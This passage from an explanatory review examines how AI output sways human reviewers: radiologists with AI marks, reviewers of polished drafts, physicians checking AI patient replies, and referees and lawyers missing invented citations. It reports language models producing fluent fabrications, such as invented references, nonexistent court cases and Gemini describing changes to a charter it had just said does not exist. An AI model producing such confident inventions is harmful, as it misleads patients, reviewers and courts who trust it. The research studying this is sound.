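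The AI's scores may have caused some of that change. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy mammogram on which the AI had marked three regions, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on this mammogram without AI, but only two did with AI. A low score may have reassured them about a spot that had worried them, which would be harmful if the spot were a cancer.

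Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib and colleagues suggest readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area. In these cases, readers' eyes paused slightly less often with AI (0.44 fixations per second) than without it (0.47). This 6% drop seems too small to explain most of the lost detections. Readers may also have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them. Sorting the misses by how long each reader's gaze rested near the cancer, as Kundel and colleagues did for lung nodules, would help distinguish between these explanations.

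AI can narrow where radiologists look even when it improves their accuracy. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) compared how 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women with and without AI. Half of the women had cancer. The radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI. They also spent more time looking at the areas it flagged and less at the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

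Readers relied on AI even more heavily in *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, a study of images from a small camera that patients swallow. They missed 211 of 1,550 lesions without AI and 18 with it. But when they used AI, they recorded no lesions that the software had not flagged.

Specialists sometimes reject AI output. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which either an AI system or a radiologist first marked the mammograms of 220 women. A radiologist acting as second reader then saw those marks and could keep them, remove them or add others. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made that reading as if a radiologist had, mainly because the second readers removed the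 AI's false alarms.

Second readers were less successful at finding cancers that the first reader, AI or human, had missed. They did so in only 20 of 52 readings. The AI and the human first readers detected about the same share of cancers on their own (83.6% and 84.3%). After the second reading, the detection rate was 85.2% when the AI had gone first and 90.7% when a radiologist had. That difference could be due to chance, but it would also be expected if readers question what the AI marks more than what it leaves unmarked. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the software.

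### Gains across a screening programme

Test sets with so many AI errors can't show whether AI support helps screening as a whole. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to Lund University, the AI's risk scores determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the software also marked suspicious findings for them.

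Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and that their reading workload fell by 44%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. These results cover interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Readers missed some of these cancers at screening, so a rise would have suggested that the AI was causing them to miss more.

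There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20%, and it narrowly did so.

Radiologists with AI support also detected a larger share of cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, while 98.5% of healthy women got a correct result in both groups. The rise in detection may overstate the benefit. Radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Some of the other additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm, which is known as overdiagnosis. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer,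 and that it tested one AI system in one country.

AI has also improved detection in colonoscopy trials. In one trial of 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 40.4% of patients without AI prompts and 54.8% with them.

These gains are compatible with the losses in the reader studies, because AI misses a much larger share of cancers in a test set chosen to include its errors than in a clinic. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers (35%) in the set that Taib and colleagues used. If it missed 10% in a clinic, and readers' detection of those cancers fell by 32 percentage points, a gain of 4 points on the other 90% would compensate, by the same weighting as for CAD.

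MASAI also changed how mammograms were assigned, since those with high risk scores got two readers. Sorting mammograms this way may also affect how people search. If AI removed half of the mammograms from a reader's pile without removing any cancers, the share with cancer would double from 0.4% to 0.8%, as Jeremy Wolfe points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). This might weaken the prevalence effect, although cancer would still be rare.

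As with CAD, AI helps some women and harms others. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* examines a more extreme use, in which no radiologist reads the mammograms that AI rules out. The AI would have ruled out 141 cancers that radiologists had detected, and kept 66 that they had missed. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, but nobody read the same woman's mammogram both with and without AI, so the trial can't show how many of the interval cancers in the AI group a radiologist would have found without AI.

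Some researchers consider that risk small. In another article in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Iris Chen and colleagues argue that radiologists can probably trust low-risk AI results in annual screening, because the cancers that AI missed in their study were few and usually small. That trust depends on the AI continuing to perform as well as it did in the study. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might not notice if its performance changes after an update to the AI or the mammography machine.

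## Whether a polished draft hides its flaws

A radiologist who works with AI sees its marks and scores. A written proposal or report usually has neither, so reviewers have to judge from the text how closely to check it. Clean grammar, tidy formatting and professional wording may reassure them, much as a film the AI left unmarked reassures a radiologist. Language models produce text with this polish by default, whether or not the content is correct.

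### Roughness as a warning

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper about research done with the help of AI agents, briefly argues that a rough draft used to give reviewers some idea of how much effort had gone into the research, and that they lose this clue when every manuscript looks equally professional.

Rough wording is a useful clue to flawed content if authors who are careless about wording also tend to be careless about content. Suppose 60% of flawed drafts written by people look rough, but only 20% of sound ones do. Roughness then multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and smoothness multiplies them by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If a third of these drafts are flawed overall, 60% of the rough ones and 20% of the smooth ones will be flawed.

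If every author uses software that cleans up the wording without changing the content, all drafts look smooth, and smoothness no longer changes the odds of a flaw. A third of the smooth drafts are then flawed, but a reviewer who still halves the odds expects flaws in only 20% of them and checks too little.

The standard signal detection model gives a rough idea of the harm. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 checks 300 drafts, 100 of them flawed. The reviewer considers misses and false alarms equally bad and uses the best criterion for what they believe the odds of a flaw to be. In this invented example, polish changes how a draft looks without affecting how well the reviewer can judge its content.

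| Drafts and reviewer | Flawed drafts missed (of 100) | False alarms (of 200 sound drafts) |
|---|---|---|
| Some drafts look rough, and the reviewer allows for it | 22 | 16 |
| All drafts look smooth, and the reviewer ignores smoothness | 26 | 18 |
| All drafts look smooth, and the reviewer still halves the odds | 38 | 9 |

The reviewer misses 4 more flawed drafts because smoothness no longer helps distinguish them from sound ones, and another 12 because the reviewer still believes it does. Learning to ignore smoothness would prevent only the 12. How much harm polish does therefore depends on how well it used to indicate sound content and how long reviewers keep trusting it after it stops doing so.

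### Whether readers stop trusting polish

Economists have studied such clues since 1973, when Michael Spence described how effort can signal ability. If able people find the effort easier than others do, they will make more of it, and employers can use it to recognise them. Writing can also signal ability, as long as it takes time to produce.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, examined written applications for coding jobs on the website Freelancer.com. Before language models spread, employers favoured workers who tailored their application to the job. A one standard deviation increase in tailoring raised the chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, on a site where bids ranged from $30 to $250. At that time, tailoring predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully. After language models spread, it no longer did, and employers' willingness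 to pay for it fell sharply.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which employers know that applications no longer carry information. These employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often. Like the 4 additional misses in the table, this loss occurs even when nobody trusts the old signal.

Readers can adjust quickly. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same website after it introduced a tool that writes cover letters. Employers couldn't see who had used it. The correlation between a tailored letter and an employer's decision to contact the worker fell by 52%, starting within a month. The drop was larger among employers who had recently hired someone in the same field. Employers also gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake. Tailoring counted for less even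 when workers had written their own letters, so they lost out too.

Reviewers may adjust more slowly than employers, because an employer who hires a bad programmer soon finds out, while a reviewer seldom learns what they missed. The comparison is also imperfect because employers were choosing between applicants, not searching for mistakes, and the letters they read were tailored, which is not quite the same as polished.

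Evidence from science is closer to the work of a reviewer. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference among papers without signs of AI assistance, but with a lower chance among papers that showed such signs. Referees' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern.

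Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak research. But the referees gave lower scores to the AI-assisted papers with the most complex writing, so the disguise can't have worked very well on them. They may still have missed particular errors, which the researchers did not count. The data are correlational and end in June 2024, and the researchers identified AI assistance from the wording of abstracts, which is unreliable.

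### One proposal in three versions

Atlassian, which makes software for teams, ran an experiment on the effect of polish. Its Teamwork Lab recruited 950 full-time office and other knowledge workers, and analysed the answers of 903 after removing suspicious responses. Each person reviewed a colleague's proposal for reducing the number of requests employees send to IT support.

The proposal contained two planted errors. It called for a self-help website but included no plan for getting employees to use it. It also measured success by visits to the website, although the aim was to reduce support requests.

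The researchers randomly assigned each reviewer to one of three versions. The first was unpolished. In the second, AI had improved the presentation, which Atlassian defines as fixing grammar, adding formatting and replacing plain words with business language. The third was the polished version with the line "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback. All three contained the same planted errors, so comparing the first two comes close to isolating the effect of polish.

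Reviewers of the polished version were 22% less likely than reviewers of the unpolished one to point out the missing plan and 15% less likely to point out the wrong measure of success. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback. They were 1.7 times as likely to agree that the author had put in a lot of effort and 2.5 times as likely to consider the draft highly finalised.

Atlassian reports that the label and the request almost entirely removed the harm. The share of reviewers who considered the draft highly finalised fell from 37% to 21%, and reviewers were again as willing to criticise it as the unpolished version. The author lost no credit, since 69% of reviewers thought the labelled draft had taken a lot of effort, compared with 64% without the label.

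This remedy takes little effort, but the experiment can't show which part of it worked. Asking for criticism may be enough to get more of it, regardless of the status line. The same request might also have helped reviewers of the unpolished version, who didn't receive it. If so, polish may still do some harm even when authors label all their drafts and ask for feedback on them.

Reviewers spent 62% more time on the polished version and read it 31% more slowly. This is hard to reconcile with Atlassian's description of polish as a signal to be less careful, because less careful reviewers would presumably have finished sooner.

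Perhaps the business language was harder to follow and left reviewers with less attention for the plan. The polished version also seems to have been longer. If reviewers spent all the recorded time reading, the two figures imply that it had between 12% and 24% more words, depending on how Atlassian calculated reading speed. Reviewers may be less likely to notice a missing plan in a longer document.

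Another possibility is that reviewers noticed the errors but did not mention them. Someone who thinks a colleague has finished a document may see little point in objecting to its basic design. That would be a higher criterion for reporting errors, and it would explain why a request for feedback helped. Atlassian does not report how often people objected to sound parts of the proposal, so there is no false-alarm rate to test this with.

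The size of the effect is uncertain too, because Atlassian gives only relative figures for detection. A 22% drop could mean a fall from 90% of reviewers to 70%, or from 20% to 16%. If the three groups were about equal, each had around 300 people. At that size, chance would be unlikely to explain a 15% drop from 80%, but it could easily explain a 15% drop from 30%.

The results concern a single document, and the company published them in a post on its own website without confidence intervals. A language model classified the reviewers' written answers. If reviewers of the polished version worded their objections more politely, the model may have missed some of them.

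Polish apparently had little effect on experienced staff. Detection dropped steeply among people under 30 and entry-level employees, but hardly changed among managers and people aged 46 or over. In mammography, too, wrong AI suggestions swayed the most experienced radiologists least. But managers tend to be older, so the age and rank results may reflect the same people. Managers may also be more used to criticising other people's proposals. Atlassian doesn't report whether the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

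### Whether easy reading passes for truth

Polish might also hide errors through what psychologists call processing fluency, which is how easy something feels to read or take in. People often treat that ease as information about the content. In one experiment, people who read exercise instructions in an easy-to-read font expected the routine to take 8.2 minutes, while those who read the same instructions in a hard-to-read font expected it to take 15.1 minutes.

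People also tend to judge a statement more plausible when it is easy to process. Repetition has this effect because a statement is easier to process the second time. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that relying on ease can be sensible when ease is a sign of something useful to know, such as the writer's competence. The paper argues that language models break this connection by making fluent text almost effortless to produce.

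Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary readers could tell true text from fluent fabrications. They wrote short academic summaries about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. The false ones matched the true ones in length and tone but contained inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China. Without any information about the summaries' source or accuracy, 81 people rated them from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The false ones averaged 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, a difference that chance could explain. One participant described the texts as "believable and well written".

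This result doesn't show that fluency misled the readers, because none of the summaries was rough. They might have done just as badly with clumsy sentences about the Hua Dynasty. In this part of the experiment, the true summary was always about quantum computing and the false ones were about silk or matcha, so the scores may partly reflect the topics. Zhang and colleagues also excluded people with expert knowledge of the subjects, so most of the readers who believed in the Hua Dynasty probably lacked the knowledge to catch the error, rather than missing it because they didn't expect it.

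Even if easy reading makes people less critical, harder reading does not seem to make them more careful. The most famous evidence that it might came from a short test of maths problems in which the obvious answer is wrong. Of the students who saw the test in a normal font, 90% made at least one mistake, compared with 35% of those who saw it in a barely legible one. But when researchers pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it, the hard-to-read font had no effect on how many problems people solved. It slowed them down slightly, with little sign that they reasoned more carefully. Other researchers have also struggled to repeat an early finding that hard-to-read text helps people learn.

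The experiment in which a hard-to-read font reduced the Moses illusion is more relevant, because the readers' task included noticing a false fact, but it was very small. *Replication of Study 1 by Song & Schwartz (2008, Social Cognition)* reports that 15 of the 17 people who saw the question in an easy-to-read font missed the false fact, compared with 8 of the 15 who saw it in a hard-to-read one. If one or two people had answered differently, chance could plausibly explain the gap.

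Song and Schwarz found that the difficult font also reduced the share of people who answered an undistorted question correctly. They attribute this to people relying less on the first answer that came to mind, which helps when that answer is wrong but hurts when it is right. The gain may therefore reflect a lower criterion rather than better discriminability.

These experiments test only part of the argument that polish hides flaws. A faint font doesn't suggest that the author was careless, so it gives readers no reason to distrust the content. Typos are a better test because they do suggest carelessness. But when researchers added them to Moses-type questions, the typos seemed to distract people from the false fact. Those questions were only a sentence long, and a reviewer who finds five typos in a report may respond differently.

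Processing fluency is also a poor explanation for Atlassian's result. Reviewers read the polished proposal more slowly than the rough one, so it was probably harder to process. If the polish influenced them, it more likely did so through what they inferred about the author's effort and the draft's status.

### How better writing changes referees' ratings

Presentation affects how experts rate academic work. Feld, Lines and Ross (2023), in *Writing Matters*, collected 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand. Two professional editors worked on each paper for a total of about six hours, and the students checked that the meaning had not changed. Thirty economists each judged five original papers and five edited ones, never both versions of the same paper. They didn't know that any papers had been edited, and only six guessed that the study was about writing.

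The economists rated the edited papers 0.4 points higher on an 11-point scale, or about 0.2 standard deviations. They were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept an edited paper for a conference, and 4.1 percentage points more likely to think that a good journal would publish it. Editing helped most when the original was poorly written. Both versions of each paper reported the same research, so the writing must have caused the difference.

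Higher ratings don't necessarily mean that the economists overlooked more flaws. Feld and colleagues planted no errors, so they couldn't count how many the economists missed. The editors also rearranged introductions and made the main findings easier to locate, which may have helped the economists see real strengths that the original writing had obscured. Feld and colleagues cite an experiment in which better-written abstracts helped undergraduates understand the research and made them more confident that they understood it.

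Clear writing could even make errors easier to find, as familiarity with a text sometimes does, because a referee who follows an argument easily might notice the weak step sooner. The economists had little opportunity to find errors this way, because they spent a median of only 4.5 minutes on each paper. That is realistic for choosing conference papers, but checking a method for errors takes longer.

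An earlier experiment found the opposite effect. In 1980, Armstrong altered the writing in the conclusions of four management papers, and experts gave the better-written versions lower ratings. Feld and colleagues consider their result more reliable because they tested more papers, used professional editors and covered whole papers instead of a single section. They also think attitudes have changed since 1980, as governments and companies have come to favour plain language. If so, what counts as a sign of quality depends on the readers and the period.

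"Polish" also covers opposite kinds of change. Feld and colleagues' editors had guidelines to replace "utilize" with "use", whereas Atlassian's version replaced plain words with business language. Kusumegi and colleagues measured long words and sentences, which good editors often remove. A finding about one kind of polish may therefore not apply to another. Plainer text should be easier to check, while more formal text may take longer to read and seem more authoritative.

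### Researchers who rated chatbot answers

The chatbot text that reviewers get already looks finished. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge chatbot answers. Six academic researchers, apparently the paper's own authors, carried out the study. One collected four chatbots' answers to 23 questions over three rounds. Three others rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The remaining two rated the same answers and then analysed their colleagues' ratings.

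The three evaluators tended to reward length and long lists of references, even when the sources were outdated or had little to do with the question. They also confused the criteria, for instance by giving an answer a lower score for correctness because it lacked detail. When one chatbot planned a journey without giving a proper train timetable, the evaluators variously gave it the lowest, a middling and the highest score for relevance.

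The last six questions were meant to mislead the chatbots by asking about things that didn't exist. When asked what had changed in a UNESCO charter on AI education, Google's Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators objected. Gemini also described the outcomes of a Brussels summit on AI and democracy that never took place, and cited respectable sources on related topics to support its account.

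Oliveira and colleagues' method can't establish their conclusion that evaluators become less able to recognise errors as answers become more fluent. All the answers were fluent, and nobody rated a rough version of the same content. The researchers did not plant a known number of errors or calculate what share the evaluators caught. They also changed the questions and the rating forms between rounds, so any change in the evaluators' performance has several possible causes.

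Fatigue is one possible explanation for the missed errors. The evaluators and analysts described the mental load as overwhelming, and a tired reader may overlook an error in any kind of prose. Another is ignorance, since an evaluator who doesn't know the rules on refunds for bus passengers can't recognise a wrong answer about them. But the evaluators were AI researchers who knew the purpose of the project, which should have made them more alert than most users, and they still let some of the wrong answers pass.

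The ratings suggest that length and references may matter more than clean grammar. Oliveira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues in which people trusted longer chatbot answers more, even when they were less accurate. Gemini used 1,551 words to answer a question about bus passengers' rights, while Mistral's Le Chat used 386. An experiment could test this by giving reviewers the same errors in short and long answers, with and without references, and in plain and formal wording. It would also help explain Atlassian's result, where the polished proposal differed from the rough one in wording, formatting and probably length.

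## What professionals miss when they check AI drafts

Doctors, referees and lawyers increasingly have to check text that a language model wrote. Experiments and public cases show which errors they let through, and the experiments also measure how often. But in neither did reviewers also check human drafts containing the same errors, so this evidence can't show whether they would have caught more of them if a person had written the text.

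### Replies to patients

More than 100 American health systems use language models to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The software drafts a reply to a patient's message, and the clinician can send it, edit it or write a new one.

Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check such drafts in a 2025 study in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. They gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages in a simulation, each with an AI draft to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

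- The name of a medicine had a typo in it.
- The advice on COVID-19 vaccination was out of date.
- The draft did not recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- A child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, but the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the faulty AI drafts. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and only one physician corrected all four drafts. The other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply. Yet 90% of the physicians said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Of those 15 physicians, at least 14 had sent a faulty reply.

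Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits, and some of them may barely have read it. But at least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have checked the draft enough to edit it and still left the error in.

The four errors probably got through for different reasons. A physician who knows a medicine well may read the intended name in place of the misspelt one, as proofreaders do. Some may have missed the vaccination error because they did not know the advice had changed. Primary care physicians should know the signs of a blood clot and of ketoacidosis, so expectation more likely explains those misses. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the problem in the reply about the child. A plausible explanation was already on the screen, and the physician had to think of a different one, like a chess player who has to look for another solution after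 seeing a familiar checkmate.

Both of those drafts also left out the most important fact. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, points out that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. Human review can work well on notes like these. In notes from speech-recognition software, it reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

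Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were sound, and that doctors are so overworked that they eagerly accept any relief. Their experiment did not vary the share of faulty drafts or the time available, so it can't separate the two explanations. Four of the 18 drafts were faulty, a larger share than the 1% or 10% in studies of the prevalence effect. If the rarity of errors contributed, it was probably because the physicians expected fewer errors than there were.

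The miss rate doesn't show how many patients receive wrong replies, because clinicians ignore most drafts in practice. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises another study, in which clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. The drafts clinicians choose to use may also be better than the rest.

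Still, in a test on 100 invented messages from cancer patients, cited by Hu and colleagues, about 7% of the AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, from which researchers concluded that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than they would writing their own. A doctor who uses the drafts to save time therefore has a reason not to check them thoroughly.

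### Deliberately wrong advice on diagnosis

A randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 gives a clearer measure of how incorrect AI text affects physicians' decisions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes how 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

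| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis as first choice | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |
| Overall score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |

These figures are averages across all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the unadjusted gap of 14 points in first choices means a gap of about 29 points on the three with wrong advice. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, so the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice may have been even larger.

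But the gap reflects both the harm of bad advice and the benefit of good advice. Some physicians in the first group may have got a diagnosis right only because ChatGPT supplied it. Similar physicians in the second group would then have missed it even without bad advice. A third group working without ChatGPT would have shown how many physicians could make each diagnosis unaided, and therefore how many gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

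Both groups had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, so time pressure alone can't explain the gap, though it may have made physicians more willing to accept advice. The physicians had also been warned that AI can be wrong, so misplaced trust in the advice is a likely cause, at least for those who could have made the diagnosis themselves.

NEJM Clinician calls the danger of plausible-sounding errors a "fluency trap". The trial didn't test whether fluency was the cause, because it had no group that received the same wrong advice in less fluent prose. Sánchez found no direct test of this idea in the medical studies that review covered.

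A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians advice from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. It tested a nudge against over-reliance by giving it to only one of two groups, so it does not compare sound advice with faulty advice.

### Invented references in accepted papers

When a language model writes a list of references, it may include papers that don't exist. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, January 2026) checked 4,841 of the papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found 100 invented references. GPTZero, which published the report, sells software for detecting AI-generated text and profits from such findings, but anyone can look up whether a paper exists.

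The faulty references appeared in 53 papers, about 1% of those checked, and three to five experts had reviewed each paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 66 of the references as complete inventions and another 27 as mixtures of real and false details, such as a real paper's authors listed with a title they never wrote. NeurIPS, quoted by Fortune (2026), suggested that authors may have produced such mixtures by giving a model a partial description of a paper and asking it for a formatted reference.

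Authors submit a final version after acceptance, so some of these references may have entered the papers after the reviewers finished. That can't be true of the 50 that GPTZero found in papers still under review for another AI conference, ICLR 2026. Some of those papers had average ratings of 8 out of 10, according to Ansari.

Other researchers have found the same problem elsewhere:

- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one invented reference, and half of these came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025.
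- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.
- Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, checked 56,381 papers on AI and computer security. The share with at least one invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

The period Xu and colleagues studied begins before language models were common, so some of these references may be human mistakes. The recent rise suggests that AI has added to them.

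These counts include only the invented references that reviewers missed. Nobody knows how many others they caught, so the counts can't be used to calculate a miss rate.

### Why a well-formed reference is seldom looked up

A reviewer can't tell from the page that a well-formed reference is false. The title may fit the subject and the authors may be familiar, so the reviewer has to search for the paper. Nearly every search will show that the paper exists. Xu and colleagues found 739 invalid references among 2.2 million, or about one in 3,000. At that rate, a reviewer who looked up 50 references in every paper would find an invalid one about once every 60 papers. The true rate is probably higher, because their software compared only titles and would miss a reference with a real title and invented authors.

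Reviewers also have more references to check than they used to. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an increase from about 15 per paper in the 1980s to more than 80 in 2024 at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. The 12 reviewers interviewed for the paper checked references selectively and considered this less important than other parts of the review. Fang and colleagues also examined the reviewer guidelines of six conferences. Only ICLR's explicitly encouraged reviewers to look up citations, and they didn't specify how many. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

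Reviewers could usually assume that anyone who cited a paper had at least seen it cited elsewhere. Careless authors got names and page numbers wrong, but a search often still led to a real paper. A language model can produce a complete, correctly formatted reference to a paper that does not exist, so correct formatting is now weaker evidence that a paper is real.

A quick check may even increase a reviewer's confidence. Ansari classified 33 of the 100 NeurIPS references as having a link or identification number that belonged to a different, real paper. A reviewer who opened the link and saw a paper might have looked no further. This would resemble the Moses illusion, in which people accept a rough match. But Ansari studied only the references, so we don't know how many reviewers tried the links.

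The best explanation for most of these misses is that nobody checked. Two of the NeurIPS references still contained placeholder text, and one listed its author as "Firstname Lastname". A reader needs no search or expertise to recognise that as an error, so the reviewers probably never read that part of the list, and apparently neither did the authors. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting in reference entries without checking them.

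Reviewers' expectations probably contributed at an earlier stage, by making it seem unnecessary to check the references. Time pressure may have contributed too, since NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions that year. But even reviewers with more time might well spend it on the paper's mathematics or experiments, because neither the guidelines nor experience gives them much reason to check the references.

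### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers have more reason to check, because courts can punish them for citing cases that don't exist. Some of the best-known firms have still cited invented cases in court. On 9 April 2026, the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a motion in a New York bankruptcy court that misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed real authorities and cited a case that did not exist. Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026) reports that the firm apologised to the judge and admitted that it had not followed its own policy, which requires lawyers to verify AI-generated material rigorously. Futurism's *Prestigious Wall Street Law Firm Humiliated When Its AI Use Is Discovered* mentions similar incidents at Morgan & Morgan and Cozen O'Connor.

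The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion, so lawyers could detect them with ordinary research. The case is not a clean test of how expectations affect review, because the two firms differed both in what they expected of the motion and in what they stood to gain from finding a fault in it. Sullivan & Cromwell's explanation points to a missing check, but the firm has not disclosed who was responsible, so outsiders can't tell whether a second lawyer read the motion and trusted it.

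In July 2026, LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* reported that the Crown Prosecution Service, the public prosecutor in England and Wales, had cited two invented cases in written submissions to the High Court. Anyone who tried to read either case would have failed to find it, so it seems that nobody looked, whatever the lawyers expected.

The best support for time pressure as a cause of missed errors comes from a Delaware case. A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief containing AI-generated authorities, but fined only two of them. The third, who was local counsel (the lawyer who represents an out-of-state team before the local court), said he had received the brief at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. He had an interest in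 saying so, although he also accepted responsibility for the errors.

An invented case is easier to catch than a misdescribed one, because a search for an invented case finds nothing. The misdescribed authorities in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion were real, so a lawyer who only confirmed that they existed would have missed the errors. The lawyer would have had to read each authority and compare it with its description in the motion.

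## Whether reviewers miss more in AI output than in human drafts

Reviewers miss many errors in both AI drafts and people's work. The *BMJ* referees and the physicians who checked AI replies both missed around 70% of the errors, but the errors, reviewers and tasks were too different to compare the two rates.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A fair comparison needs the same errors in both kinds of draft. Researchers could plant errors in rough drafts written by people, have a language model rewrite each draft in its usual style, and check that every error survived unchanged. The two versions should be about the same length, since errors may be harder to spot in a longer document. For each version, the researchers would tell a random half of the reviewers that an AI wrote it and the other half that a colleague did, so half of the labels would be false.

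Some invented miss rates show why the false labels matter.

| Draft | Reviewers think a colleague wrote it | Reviewers think an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Rough human draft | 40% missed | 30% missed |
| Same content in AI style | 50% missed | 40% missed |

In this example, AI style raises the miss rate by 10 percentage points and the AI label lowers it by 10. A study with only true labels would find a 40% miss rate for both human text labelled as human and AI text labelled as AI, which would wrongly suggest that AI text makes no difference. Reviewers would still miss 50% of the errors in AI text that someone passed off as their own.

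The reviewers should be people who do this kind of checking at work. Each document should contain few errors, so that finding one doesn't put the reviewer on guard for the rest. Reviewers would also need to see sound passages, so that the researchers could measure how often they flag errors that aren't there. Afterwards, the researchers would point out each missed error and ask whether the reviewer recognised it as an error, to separate misses caused by expectation from those caused by lack of knowledge.

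Such an experiment would need about 770 reviewers, each judging one error, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misses from 40% to 50%. It would need about 3,100 to have the same chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the label's effect on AI-styled drafts and its effect on rough ones. Few researchers can recruit that many radiologists or senior programmers. Giving each reviewer several documents would reduce the number needed, but the later documents would be weaker tests because reviewers might by then suspect planted errors.

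Atlassian's experiment compared a rough and a polished version of one proposal but did not vary who reviewers thought had written it. Most other studies either test how labeling the author as AI or human affects reviewers, or compare AI and human work without planting errors.

### When the style gives the author away

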